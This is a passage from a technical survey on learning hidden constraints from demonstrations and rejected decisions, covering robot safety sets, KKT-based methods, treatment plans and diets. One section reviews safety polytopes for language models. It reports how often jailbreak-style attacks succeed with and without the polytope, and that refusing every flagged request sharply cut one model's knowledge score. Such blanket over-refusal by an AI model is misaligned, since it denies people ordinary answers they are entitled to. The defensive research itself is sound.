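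When the cost adds up over time, the observer can sample a replacement for a short segment and keep the rest of the trajectory, because lowering the segment's cost lowers the total cost. This works less well for robots with restrictive dynamics. A car can't shift sideways at one moment and return to its original path the next, so changing one state usually means changing several others. In the extreme case, the dynamics allow only one way to get from the start of a segment to its end, and the observer has no alternatives to sample.

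### Four demonstrations on a 5 × 5 grid

The grid with the U-shaped obstacle from the background section shows how much the cheaper trajectories contribute. The grid is small enough that Chou and colleagues could list every shorter path instead of sampling. They counted the unsafe sets that agreed with the data after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | Cells visited so far | Consistent unsafe sets, safe data only | Consistent unsafe sets, with inferred unsafe trajectories |
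|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 13 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 256 | 3 |

The safe data show only that the visited cells are safe. After one demonstration, 18 cells are unvisited and each could be safe or unsafe, so there are 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible sets. The shorter paths rule out about 96 percent of these.

After four demonstrations, eight cells are unvisited. Six are unsafe in all three remaining sets, so the observer knows they are unsafe. The other two are the undecided pair from the background section. At least one of them is unsafe, so there are three possible sets. Chou and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to the cost function, since path length doesn't distinguish between the two cells.

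### Why only a shell of the unsafe set can be learned

Even with unlimited demonstrations, the observer can't learn the interior of a large obstacle without knowing something about its shape. Suppose the robot moves at most Δx in each step. To conclude that a particular state is unsafe, the observer must find a trajectory through it with a lower objective value than the demonstrated one and know that every other state on that trajectory is safe. The states just before and after the unsafe state are then safe and at most Δx away, so the unsafe state lies within Δx of the obstacle's boundary.

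For a square obstacle with sides of length 10 and a robot that moves at most 1 per step, the observer can identify at most the outer 36 percent of the obstacle's area. This outer shell gets thinner as the time between states shrinks, and for continuous trajectories it reduces to the boundary.

Knowing the complete shell would be enough to avoid collisions, since a robot with the same step limit can't reach the interior without landing in the shell first. But the observer usually learns only part of it. When a robot that minimizes path length moves straight along a wall, no shorter path cuts into the wall at a single state, so the area behind a long straight edge remains undecided. Every safe state can be learned, because some optimal demonstration passes through it.

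### When the certified cells are truly unsafe

Chou and colleagues give conditions under which every cell that the method certifies as unsafe is truly unsafe. For robots that move in discrete steps, it is sufficient that the unsafe set is at least Δx thick, meaning that a point moved straight inward from anywhere on the boundary, by any distance up to Δx, stays inside the set.

Continuous trajectories need two other conditions, because the program uses only the states at selected times:

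- No cell contains both safe and unsafe states.
- The selected times include at least one state in every cell that a sampled trajectory crosses.

If the second condition fails, a trajectory may cross an unsafe cell between two selected times. The program then has no variable for that cell on the trajectory but still requires one of the recorded cells to be unsafe. If all but one of the recorded cells are known to be safe, the program certifies the last one as unsafe, even though it may be safe.

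When only the first condition holds, every cell certified as unsafe lies within a distance of the true unsafe set equal to the robot's maximum speed multiplied by the duration of the longest sampled segment. Short segments keep this distance small and also locate violations more precisely. In the test with the simulated car, the method wrongly certified a cluster of cells near the obstacle. If a later demonstration passes through a certified cell, the observer can correct the error, because the cell is now known to be safe, and discards the sampled trajectory that implied otherwise.

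### From grid cells to parameters

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten cells per dimension, the six dimensions of a robot arm's position and orientation require a million cells. Describing the states differently can sometimes avoid this growth. In one test, a robot slipped wherever the slope of the ground was 0.05 or more. Chou and colleagues divided the possible slopes, rather than the terrain, into cells and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration.

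Chou and colleagues (2019) removed the grid. Their program searches for the parameters of a constraint with a known form, such as the edges of a box. Every demonstrated state must lie outside the unsafe set, and each trajectory that scores better than the demonstration on the task's objective must have at least one state inside it. Because the form links different states, the program can certify states that no trajectory has visited, including states inside an obstacle. For robots that move in discrete steps, the proof no longer requires a minimum thickness.

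Knowing the form of the unsafe set helped in a test where a simulated arm pushed a block across a table. The arm couldn't move the block freely enough for the researchers to vary short segments, so each trajectory that scored better than a demonstration contained many states that might be unsafe. Given that the unsafe set was a box, the method still classified safe and unsafe positions without error after two demonstrations. A neural network trained on the same trajectories did worse because it couldn't accurately represent the constraint that at least one state on each better-scoring trajectory is unsafe.

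The integer program still grows with every sampled trajectory, and sampling remains difficult for robots with complicated dynamics. The next version of the method doesn't need sampled trajectories.

### Constraints that make a demonstration locally optimal

Chou and colleagues (2020) search directly for constraints under which each demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions. This requires only local optimality. Let ξ be a demonstration with cost c(ξ), and let g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 be the hidden constraints, with unknown parameters θ. Let h(ξ) = 0 be the known equations, such as the robot's dynamics. Leaving out the known inequalities, which work in the same way as the hidden ones, the conditions are:

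- **Feasibility:** g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 and h(ξ) = 0
- **Nonnegative multipliers:** λ ≥ 0
- **Complementary slackness:** λᵢgᵢ(ξ, θ) = 0 for every hidden constraint i
- **Stationarity:** ∇c(ξ) + Σλᵢ∇gᵢ(ξ, θ) + Σνⱼ∇hⱼ(ξ) = 0

Stationarity means that any small change to the trajectory that would reduce the cost would also violate a constraint. The multiplier λᵢ measures how fast the cost would fall if constraint i were relaxed. Complementary slackness allows λᵢ to be positive only if the trajectory touches that constraint. So if neither the cost nor the dynamics explains a bend in the path, the path must touch a hidden constraint there.

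The two-variable example shows how the conditions determine parameters. Suppose the observer knows that the hidden constraints are upper limits on the two quantities, x₁ ≤ θ₁ and x₂ ≤ θ₂. Maximizing x₁ + x₂ is the same as minimizing −x₁ − x₂. None of the known constraints is tight at (2, 2), so stationarity requires:

−1 + λ₁ = 0 and −1 + λ₂ = 0

Both multipliers equal 1, so both limits must be tight at (2, 2). This single optimal decision therefore determines the true feasible set, with θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 2.

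If there might also be a limit on the sum, x₁ + x₂ ≤ θ₃, stationarity requires only that λ₁ + λ₃ = 1 and λ₂ + λ₃ = 1. The decision then has two basic explanations. Either the separate limits are tight, with θ₁ = θ₂ = 2 and θ₃ at least 4, or the limit on the sum is tight, with θ₃ = 4 and both θ₁ and θ₂ at least 2. The inner set still has an area of 3.5, but the outer set grows to 7.5.

### The mixed-integer program

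A solver represents these alternatives with binary variables. For the limit x₁ ≤ θ₁, let z be 0 or 1 and let M be a large number. The solver imposes:

- λ₁ ≤ Mz
- θ₁ − x₁ ≤ M(1 − z)

If z = 0, the multiplier must be zero, and if z = 1, the limit must be tight. M must be large enough not to exclude the true parameters.

Obstacles require more binary variables, because a state is outside a box if it lies beyond at least one face, and the variables must select such a face for each state and each box. If the directions of the faces are known but their positions are not, the stationarity condition contains products of binary and continuous variables. Rewriting these products exactly as linear inequalities makes the whole problem a mixed-integer linear program.

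If the directions are also unknown, the condition multiplies unknown constraint parameters by unknown multipliers, and no exact linear version exists. Chou and colleagues replace each product with a new variable. This variable must be zero whenever the trajectory doesn't touch the constraint, and can otherwise take any value within preset limits. The relaxation admits extra candidates, so by the lemma on collections of constraints, it can only loosen the bounds. The program no longer returns usable parameters, but it can still be used to check whether a state is certainly safe or unsafe.

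In a test of the relaxed version, a robot arm had to keep a heavy object outside an elliptical zone around glassware. Two demonstrations were enough to determine the entire safe and unsafe sets, and each query took 0.073 seconds on average.

### Certifying single states and whole boxes

To query a state p, the observer runs the two searches from the background section, adding the condition g(p, θ) > 0 to this program in the first and g(p, θ) ≤ 0 in the second.

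In the two-variable example with three possible limits, making (0.5, 1) infeasible would require θ₁ < 0.5, θ₂ < 1 or θ₃ < 1.5. Each of these would also exclude (2, 2), so (0.5, 1) is certainly feasible. Both searches succeed for (3, 0.5), so it remains undecided. Setting θ₁ = 2 excludes it, while setting θ₁ = 3 and θ₃ = 4 admits it.

Queries can't cover a continuous space one state at a time, so Chou and colleagues also certify regions. The solver looks for the smallest distance ε at which some point p′ is unsafe under some remaining candidate:

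minimize ε subject to the KKT conditions, ‖p′ − p‖∞ ≤ ε and g(p′, θ) > 0

The distance ‖p′ − p‖∞ is the largest difference in any coordinate, so the points within a given distance of p form a box. Every point closer to p than the minimum ε is safe under all candidates. Around (1, 1) in the example, the nearest point that any candidate excludes has a coordinate just above 2, so ε is 1. One run is enough to certify that the square between 0 and 2 satisfies the hidden limits. The observer still has to check the known constraints separately.

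These certificates are valid by the argument in the background section, because the true parameters always satisfy the KKT conditions. But the solver has to prove that no candidate makes p unsafe. If it runs out of time first, p must remain undecided.

### Tests with a robot bartender and a quadrotor

In the main test with human demonstrations, a simulated arm with seven joints had to carry drinks to a customer without spilling them, hitting the furniture or coming too close to the customer. People guided the arm through five demonstrations in virtual reality. The 15 unknown parameters described the bar top, the cabinet, the permitted orientations of the drink and a zone around the customer. The zone also prevented sweeping movements that the customer might find aggressive. The program tracked 18 points on the arm's surface to account for its full volume.

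The second test used six computer-generated demonstrations of a simulated quadrotor carrying a delicate payload between two buildings. The 23 unknown parameters described the buildings and the limits on tilt, angular velocity and control effort. The observer also didn't know the exact cost function, only that each of its six weights lay between 0.01 and 3.

| | Robot bartender | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
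| Demonstrations | 5, by people | 6, by computer |
| Unknown constraint parameters | 15 | 23 |
| Time to find one consistent constraint | 17.2 seconds | 19.4 seconds |
| Average time to query one state | 16.4 seconds | 26.6 seconds |
| Average time to certify one box | 12.1 seconds | 43.0 seconds |

In the bartender test, the certified safe and unsafe sets matched the true sets exactly. The theorem didn't guarantee this, because the human demonstrations were only approximately optimal and the solver had to minimize violations of the KKT conditions instead of requiring the conditions to hold exactly. At 16.4 seconds per state, checking 1,000 states individually would take more than four and a half hours, but checking whether a state lies in an already certified box is almost instantaneous.

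The 2019 method learned the orientation limits fairly well in the same test but didn't learn that the bar top and cabinet were unsafe. Tracking 18 points multiplied the size of its program, so the program couldn't include enough sampled trajectories.

In the quadrotor test, the KKT method first modeled the buildings as a single box, then added a second because no single box could explain the demonstrations. The 2019 method, which had the advantage of being given the exact cost, performed comparably on some simpler constraints, such as limits on angular velocity. It had trouble with the buildings because a quadrotor can't change its position at one moment without affecting its motion just before and after. A lower-cost trajectory might also have violated any of several unknown constraints, and the one the program selected changed as more data was added.

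The KKT method requires equations for the robot's dynamics, while the sampling methods of 2019 need only a simulator. The KKT optimization problem also grows with every demonstration, so uninformative demonstrations add computing time without tightening the bounds.

### Requesting demonstrations that touch the constraint

The easiest way to avoid uninformative demonstrations is to choose the tasks, as Qiu and colleagues do by selecting the start and goal of each new demonstration. For each plausible constraint drawn from their statistical model, they find the point on its boundary where the model is least certain. They place the start and goal on either side of the suspected obstacle, so that the direct route between them passes just behind this point. If there is an obstacle, the demonstrator has to bend around it and will probably touch it near that point. If the demonstrator goes straight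 through, the observer learns that the route is safe.

When the boundary curves the other way, as it does inside a corner, Qiu and colleagues search in a different direction. Since they don't know the shape in advance, they request demonstrations of both kinds. In tests with a simulated ground vehicle, a simulated quadrotor and a real robot arm, this method produced more accurate constraints than choosing starts and goals at random. Their model doesn't certify states, but an observer who wants worst-case bounds could choose tasks the same way, so that the direct route passes through the undecided region.

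### Robots that interact

Some constraints, such as a minimum distance between two robots, depend on several robots at once and don't mark any particular location as unsafe. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, extend the KKT method to such constraints. They assume the demonstrations are local Nash equilibria, which means that no robot could reduce its own cost by slightly changing its trajectory while the others kept theirs fixed. Each robot's trajectory then satisfies its own KKT conditions, and the method solves for constraint parameters consistent with all the robots' conditions.

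The method certifies joint trajectories instead of locations. The proof is the same as before, except that it uses the Nash assumption instead of local optimality. This assumption is more demanding because each robot must respond well to what the others actually do. If one robot swerves because it misjudges where another is heading, the detour may be mistaken for evidence of a larger minimum distance.

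In simulations and experiments with ground robots, the method recovered collision-avoidance, line-of-sight and proximity constraints. The 2020 method, applied to the robots without modeling their interaction, couldn't recover the constraints accurately while satisfying the stationarity condition.

A demonstrator may also keep a distance from obstacles to allow for noise. An observer who ignores this could mistake the edge of the safety margin for the edge of the obstacle. In *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations*, Chiu, Zhang and Chou (2025) therefore model a demonstrator who satisfies the constraints even under the worst possible noise, and apply the KKT conditions to that demonstrator's optimization problem instead.

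### Newer methods that return a single constraint

Recent methods still treat lower-cost trajectories as unsafe, though often without certified sets. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) simulates random control inputs, keeps the trajectories with lower cost than the demonstration, and looks for one set of constraint parameters that fits them. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) applies the KKT conditions to points tracked in visual demonstrations. Its planner treats the inferred constraint as a hard limit and adds a margin for disturbances to the motion. With either method, finding out which states the data leave undecided would still require running the two searches for each state.

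Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit a model of the robot's movements to the demonstrations, so the dynamics need not be known beforehand. When the form of the constraint is known, they use this model in a mixed-integer program like the 2020 one. From a single demonstration, they recovered a quadrotor's limit of 64 exactly and estimated a swimming robot's limit of 0.04 as 0.048. An error in the learned dynamics can make the true parameters fail the KKT conditions, so the proof of the certificates no longer applies.

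When the form is unknown, the method uses the neural network described in the background section. Its simulated trajectories are short variations of the demonstrations, so comparing their rewards requires an estimate of the reward still to come. Without that estimate, the method might count a move as an improvement when it gains reward now but leaves the robot in a worse position to earn reward later.

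The evidence still shows only that at least one state in the variation is unsafe, but Zhang and colleagues train the network to give the variation's states a high average score for being unsafe. They chose this because it makes training easier and because they found that many states in these variations were unsafe. However, raising the average can also raise the scores of safe states.

On four simulated mazes, the predicted and true unsafe regions had an average overlap of 0.707, measured as shared area divided by combined area. The best earlier method reached 0.425, even though it also had data from trajectories that might violate the constraint. For every method, the researchers counted the 15 percent of positions with the highest scores as unsafe, so the comparison measures how well each method ranks positions by danger but not how well it would place the boundary on its own.

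## Adding rejected and unsafe examples

Sometimes an observer has direct evidence that an option is infeasible, such as when an oncologist rejects a treatment plan, a supplier refuses an order, or a robot hits a wall. Each event can also rule out many other options, even if the observer doesn't know the decision maker's objective.

### What one rejected option proves

Suppose the feasible set is convex and contains H, the convex hull of the accepted decisions. If an option r is infeasible, so is every option p of the form:

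p = r + t(r − h), with h in H and t ≥ 0

The option p lies beyond r on a straight line from some option h in the hull. Rearranging the formula gives r = (p + th)/(1 + t), which is a weighted average of p and h, so if p were feasible, r would be too. The options ruled out in this way form a cone with its tip at r, opening away from the hull. We call this cone the exclusion region of r.

Suppose the decision maker in the two-variable example rejects (2.5, 1). The exclusion region lies below the line x₂ = 1 and to the right of the line from (2.5, 1) to (3, 0). Removing it from the outer set reduces the set's area from 7.5 to 6.75. The region includes (3, 0.5), whose feasibility could not be determined from the accepted decisions and the objective alone. The rejection rules out (3, 0.5) because (2.5, 1) is a weighted average of (3, 0.5), with weight 2/3, and (1.5, 2), with weight 1/3.

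The outer set is no longer convex. It still contains (2.5, 1.5) and (2.9, 0), but not their midpoint, (2.7, 0.75). At least one of the two options must therefore be infeasible, and the data don't determine which.

The rejection of r can't rule out any more options. For any option p that remains in the outer set, the hull of p and the accepted decisions doesn't contain r, so that hull could be the true feasible set. With several rejections, the observer removes the exclusion region of each. A computer can check an option without constructing these regions. It adds the option to the accepted decisions and runs the hull membership test on every rejected decision. If any rejected decision falls inside the enlarged hull, the option must be infeasible.

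The inner set doesn't change. H contains every accepted decision and excludes r, so it is still a possible feasible set, and nothing outside it is certainly feasible. The undecided area in the example therefore falls by the same 0.75, from 6.5 to 5.75. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi assume that r never lies inside H, because if it did, either a label would be wrong or the feasible set would be nonconvex.

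Infeasible examples can enlarge the inner set when the observer knows more about the constraint's form. For example, if the observer knows that the only obstacle in a room is an axis-aligned square with sides of length 1, a single collision is enough to infer that every position more than 1 away from the collision point in either coordinate is safe.

### Rejections close to the hull

A rejection removes more of the outer set when it is close to the accepted decisions, because the cone behind it is wider:

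| Rejected option | Area of outer set |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| (3, 2) | 7.5 |
| (2.5, 1) | 6.75 |
| (2.1, 1.5) | 5.93 |

Rejecting (3, 2) adds no information. Its sum is 5, and every other option in the cone behind it has a larger sum, so the objective had already ruled them all out.

Rejections are especially useful when the objective is unknown. The outer set in the example is then the unbounded region that the known constraints allow. Rejecting both (2.1, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.1) would reduce the outer set to an area of 4.45. These two rejections would rule out more than knowing that (2, 2) maximizes the sum.

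### What the rejection has to mean

The argument fails if the decision maker rejected the option for a reason other than infeasibility. An oncologist may send back an acceptable plan because a better one seems achievable. The exclusion region of that plan could then contain other acceptable plans, so the observer should ask why the oncologist rejected it.

The oncologist's reason for rejecting a plan can also add information. If the reason is that the plan's dose to the heart exceeded a fixed limit, every plan with at least that dose to the heart is infeasible too, whether or not the feasible set is convex.

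If the feasible set may be nonconvex and the observer doesn't know why an option was rejected, the rejection rules out only that option. Measuring how much the option violated a limit can also rule out nearby options, by the Lipschitz argument from the section on the inner set. If the constraint function g equals m > 0 at the rejected option and changes by at most L per unit of distance, every option closer than m/L is infeasible. For the hidden limits in the example, g is 0.5 at (2.5, 1) and L is 1, so every option closer than 0.5 to that point is infeasible. This includes (2.1, 1.2), which the cone leaves undecided.

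### Fitting constraints to both kinds of decision

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi search for a set of constraints that explains accepted and rejected decisions together. An accepted decision must satisfy every constraint, but a rejected decision needs to violate only one, and the observer usually doesn't know which. Their model covers convex constraints in general. For linear constraints aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ, accepted decisions xᵏ and rejected decisions rʲ, a solver can express the conditions as follows:

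- aᵢ·xᵏ ≥ bᵢ for every accepted decision and every constraint
- aᵢ·rʲ ≤ bᵢ − ε + M(1 − zᵢⱼ) for every rejected decision and every constraint
- Σᵢ zᵢⱼ ≥ 1 for every rejected decision

Each zᵢⱼ is 0 or 1, and M is a large number. If zᵢⱼ = 1, the second condition requires rejected decision j to violate constraint i by at least ε. If zᵢⱼ = 0, it has no effect. The third condition requires each rejected decision to violate at least one constraint. *DEMONSTRATE* also uses binary variables to record which constraints a simulated lower-cost trajectory violates.

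The small margin ε is necessary because solvers can't enforce a strict inequality. If ε is too large, the model may have no solution when a rejected decision lies very close to the hull.

The preferred decision must also remain optimal. Including the tangent half-space among the constraints ensures this. If a rejected decision lies outside this half-space or violates a known constraint, its rejection is already explained and it needs no binary variables.

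The solver also needs the number of constraints as an input. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi show that m + 1 constraints are enough for m rejected decisions. One is the tangent half-space, which keeps the preferred decision optimal. Since no rejected decision lies in the hull, a flat boundary can separate each one from all the accepted decisions, which adds at most m more constraints. Fewer may be enough, because one boundary can exclude several rejected decisions. In the example, x₁ ≤ 2 would account for rejections at both (2.5, 1) and (2.1, 1.5).

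An observer who accepts one constraint per rejected decision can find each boundary separately, without binary variables. Binary variables let the solver search for a smaller or better-fitting set of constraints, but their number grows quickly. With 100 rejected decisions and 100 constraints to learn, there are 10,000 binary variables.

The bound assumes that the chosen form of constraint can separate any rejected decision from the hull. Suppose the observer believes that the hidden constraints are upper limits on x₁ and x₂, but the decision maker rejects (0.5, 1). This point lies outside the hull, but any upper limit that excludes it would also exclude (2, 2), so no number of upper limits can fit the observations.

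Every solution reproduces the labels in the data, but other feasible sets may reproduce them too. After a rejection at (2.5, 1), both x₁ ≤ 2.1 and x₁ ≤ 2.4 are consistent with the data, but only the second allows (2.3, 1.5). The fitted region therefore gives no worst-case guarantee for new decisions. To get one, the observer can run the two searches from the background section, one with the new option added to the accepted decisions and the other with it added to the rejected ones. The answer is reliable if the model allows enough constraints and the margin ε doesn't rule out the true ones.

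### Breast cancer treatment plans

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi tested their approach on radiation therapy for breast cancer. They had five real treatment plans, four accepted and one rejected, and added 100 synthetic plans that inherited these labels. In each of 50 repetitions, they used 60 percent of the data to learn the acceptability criteria and the rest to test them. They compared the learned criteria with clinical guidelines and concluded that such criteria could lead to plans that are almost sure to be accepted.

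The design gives limited support for that conclusion. Repeating the split 50 times shows how much the results depend on which plans the model sees, but it doesn't add any decisions by an oncologist. All the rejected examples derive from a single real rejection, so the study contains little information about the different reasons an oncologist might reject a plan. A synthetic plan may also be mislabeled, because it keeps the label of the plan it was derived from even if an oncologist would have judged it differently.

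The guidelines are also a weak baseline, because most accepted plans miss at least one of them. Applying them strictly would reject most of the plans that oncologists accept. A comparison with an ordinary classifier trained on the same plans would have shown whether the optimization model itself contributed anything. A stronger study would use new patients and have an oncologist judge each test plan.

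### Unlabeled states from high-reward trajectories

In robotics, infeasible examples often lack precise labels. If a simulated trajectory earns more reward than an optimal demonstration, at least one of its states is infeasible, but the rest may be feasible. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats such states as unlabeled. Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier from labeled examples of one class and an unlabeled mixture of both. Here the demonstrated states are the feasible examples, and the simulated states are the mixture.

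Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Update a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current estimate of the constraint.
2. Run the policy from the starting points of the demonstrations, and keep the trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstrations, after allowing for a chosen degree of suboptimality.
3. Label a state on these trajectories "reliably infeasible" if its average distance to the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold.
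4. Train a neural network to separate the reliably infeasible states, including those from earlier rounds, from the demonstrated states.

The policy tends to exploit errors in the current constraint, so new trajectories concentrate near the constraint's boundary, where the network needs the most correction. When demonstrations pass close to the true boundary, infeasible states just beyond it may be too near the demonstrations to exceed the threshold. The third step therefore also adds the state on each trajectory closest to those already labeled infeasible.

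The labels in the third step don't follow from the data. A shortcut through an obstacle may also cross open space that no demonstrator needed to visit, and the method could label that space infeasible. Peng and Billard acknowledge that the threshold is hard to choose and reflects the user's belief about the size of the infeasible region. With a threshold of zero, nearly every unvisited state would count as infeasible. In a test on a simulated running robot with an 18-dimensional state, they chose the threshold by assuming that about 80 percent of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were reliably infeasible.

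They tested two kinds of policy on a task in which a simulated robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders. One was trained with reinforcement learning, and the other bent a straight-line motion around the learned obstacle.

| | Reinforcement learning | Modified straight-line motion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of truly infeasible states marked infeasible | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Share of states marked infeasible that truly were | 47.6% | 42.1% |
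| Share of time steps that violated the true constraint | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| Training time | 13.4 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The robots rarely hit anything, but more than half of the space they learned to avoid was safe. That may be a reasonable trade-off for an arm with plenty of room, but in a cluttered kitchen it could leave the arm without a route.

A proof guarantees that the straight-line method's policy never violates the learned constraint, but the policy violated the true constraint in 0.15 percent of steps.

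In another test, the arm inferred a person's preferred speed limits from 30 demonstrations. It broke the true limits in 3.5 percent of steps, compared with 28.1 percent for an earlier method based on maximum likelihood. The true limits formed a box, but neither method used this fact. An observer who knew it could have guaranteed that the arm never exceeded the true limits by using the highest demonstrated speed in each direction as the limit.

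The threshold in the third step replaces the assumption, required by many positive-unlabeled methods, that the demonstrations and the policy visit feasible states in similar proportions. Peng and Billard consider this unrealistic, since an expert and a policy that cuts corners may move through different parts of the safe space. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) describes an earlier procedure that trains a network to distinguish demonstrated states from unlabeled ones, then moves the cutoff so that the network classifies states as feasible or infeasible. This procedure doesn't pick out reliably infeasible states. Neither method provides a worst-case guarantee for its classifier.

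### Safety polytopes for language models

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) uses texts labeled safe or unsafe to learn what a language model shouldn't write. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. Chen and colleagues take these lists from one layer and fit a polytope, a region with flat sides, that should contain the lists for safe texts and exclude those for unsafe ones.

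The idea comes from the hull of safe policies that Lindner and colleagues used for driving. The lists contain 1,536 or 4,096 numbers, far too many to compute a hull's facets, so Chen and colleagues train the polytope as a classifier instead.

Let f be the features of a text, which a small trained network computes from the model's list of numbers. The polytope consists of all f that satisfy φₖ·f ≤ ξₖ for each of K facets. Training minimizes the sum of these penalties, along with terms that keep the features sparse and the coefficients small:

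- **For a safe text:** max(0, κ + φₖ·f − ξₖ), added up over all facets
- **For an unsafe text:** max(0, κ − φₖ·f + ξₖ), for one assigned facet

A safe text incurs no penalty if it satisfies every constraint by a margin of κ, and an unsafe text incurs none if it violates its assigned constraint by the same margin. These are the conditions in Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi's model, with two changes. A heuristic, rather than binary variables, assigns unsafe texts to facets, and training allows some errors if they lower the total penalty. A safe text may therefore be outside the polytope and an unsafe one inside it.

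While the language model writes, the program checks each new representation. If one lies outside the polytope, the program searches for the smallest change that would bring it back inside, and the model continues from the changed representation. In practice, the program takes only a few steps toward that smallest change.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three small models from 2023 and 2024, using nine kinds of attack meant to make a model produce harmful text. For each model, they trained the polytope on examples of the three most effective attacks.

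| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the polytope | With the polytope | Texts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 91.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 84.0% |

The models' scores on a broad test of academic knowledge hardly changed. An ordinary neural network of the same size classified texts more accurately than the polytope but was worse at steering the models away from harmful answers. Accurate classification alone evidently doesn't provide a useful direction for correcting a representation.

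The errors in the last column show that the polytope isn't an inner set, and it isn't an outer set either, because it excludes some harmless text. When the program refused every request that the polytope marked as unsafe, Ministral-8B's score on the knowledge test fell from 63.4 to 28.5 percent, so many ordinary exam questions must have fallen outside the polytope. Steering avoided this loss, but under many attacks it made the same model's answers incoherent, and such answers may be harmless without being useful. Chen and colleagues note that the existing theory for learning polytopes depends on strong assumptions that are hard to verify in practice, so it doesn't yet give formal guarantees for language models.

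The facets help people interpret what the polytope has learned. Although the training data contained no categories of harm, one facet responded strongly to descriptions of kidnapping and another to bullying. Attack success stopped improving at about 20 to 30 facets, and many facets were rarely active during training.

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, found that far fewer facets are enough when each category of harm has its own polytope. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each representation using a small number of active features. They then grouped the unsafe texts by similarity and used the groups to choose the facets' initial directions. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B model, two facets worked best in 12 of 14 categories. The version trained to follow instructions reached accuracies of 95 to 99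 percent in the 13 categories with results, but the base version's lowest accuracy was 81 percent. Two facets are enough only because the method tolerates some errors, since exact separation could have required a facet for every unsafe text.

Uehara and colleagues also replaced the flat facets with cones. A text counts as unsafe if its features lie inside a cone, and training adjusts the cone's direction and width. The exclusion region of a rejected option is also a cone, but the accepted decisions determine its width, and every point inside it must be infeasible if the assumptions hold. Points inside a fitted cone are not guaranteed to be unsafe. Fitted cones also make the safe region nonconvex, so a mixture of two safe representations may be unsafe. Uehara and colleagues tested both shapes only on texts from the dataset they used for training, and left attacks designed to evade the classifier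 for future work.

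## Choosing one region between the bounds

A person can investigate an undecided option, but most planning software has to treat each option as either feasible or infeasible. A program that looks for the best treatment plan, for example, has to search a single region. The inner set may leave out most of the plans an oncologist would accept, and the outer set may include many the oncologist would reject, so a planner may want a region between the two.

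The observed decisions don't determine which feasible set between the bounds is the true one, so choosing one requires a preference that isn't in the data. Ren and colleagues encountered this in a simulated power network with five regions and five transmission lines. They gave their method 100 records of costs, demands and plant outputs, and used it to infer which of ten possible lines existed. It returned a network with only four lines that still explained every record perfectly. The two networks could behave differently if a line failed, but the records aren't enough to tell which one is real.

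### Regions returned by different loss functions

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh express this preference as a loss function. Their solver considers only consistent regions and returns one with the lowest loss. They tried several losses on the five decisions in the two-variable example, with four unknown constraints. The areas below also use the nonnegativity conditions from the running example:

| Loss function | What it minimizes | Region returned | Area |
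|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Change from constraints the user expects | The expected region, adjusted to admit every observation | Depends on the user |
| Indifference | Nothing | The outer set | 7.5 |
| Adjacency | Total distance between observations and constraints | The part of the outer set with x₂ ≥ 1 | 4.5 |
| Compactness | Each observation's distance to its nearest constraint | Three sides of the inner square, with the fourth left open | 1.5 or 2, depending on the open side |
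| Fairness | Differences between the observations' total distances | A region with four distinct constraints | Not determined by the loss |
| Fairness, then adjacency | Total distance, among the fairest regions | The inner set | 1 |

With adherence, the solver returns the expected constraints unchanged if they already admit every observation, even if they are loose. Otherwise, it changes them as little as possible. A clinic could start from its written dose guidelines, and the method would relax any that accepted plans have not met.

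The other results are partly arbitrary, because several regions can have the same loss. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh measure distance as the slack aᵢ·x − bᵢ, after scaling each constraint so that its coefficients sum to 1 or −1. The slacks at the five decisions add up to 2.5 for both x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4. Four copies of either constraint therefore have an adjacency loss of 10, and so do the four sides of the inner square. In this example, adjacency doesn't distinguish the largest region from the smallest.

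Fairness spreads the constraints around the observations but doesn't determine how far away the constraints are. The square between 1 and 2 is perfectly fair because every observation has the same total distance, 2. The square between 0 and 3 is also perfectly fair, with every total equal to 6.

The solver first finds the lowest fairness loss, then minimizes the adjacency loss while keeping the fairness loss at that minimum. This produced the inner set, but the method doesn't guarantee that result. Two copies of x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 and two of x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 score equally well on both losses but leave a region with an area of 6. Anyone who wants the inner set can compute the convex hull directly.

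### Constraints inferred from a dieter's records

For the dieter's 100 daily records, Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh used fairness followed by compactness. They started with eight known limits on nutrients and servings and inferred 30 more constraints on the 26 foods. They then compared the recommended diets with the records by adding up the differences in servings across all foods and averaging over the 100 days:

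| Objective | Average distance with known limits only | With inferred constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize protein | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Minimize sodium | 19.0 | 14.5 |

With the inferred constraints, the high-protein diet contained moderate amounts of more foods instead of large servings of juice and sausage. The low-sodium diet increased from three foods, including large amounts of fruit, to six.

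Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh describe the new diets as more palatable, but the study measured only their similarity to past diets. The losses place constraints close to past diets, so the method largely guarantees this similarity. The dieter might have liked a quite different diet, or might have disliked some of the new combinations. A stronger test would be to have dieters rate the recommendations or try them for a few days.

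### Interpolating between the inner and outer sets

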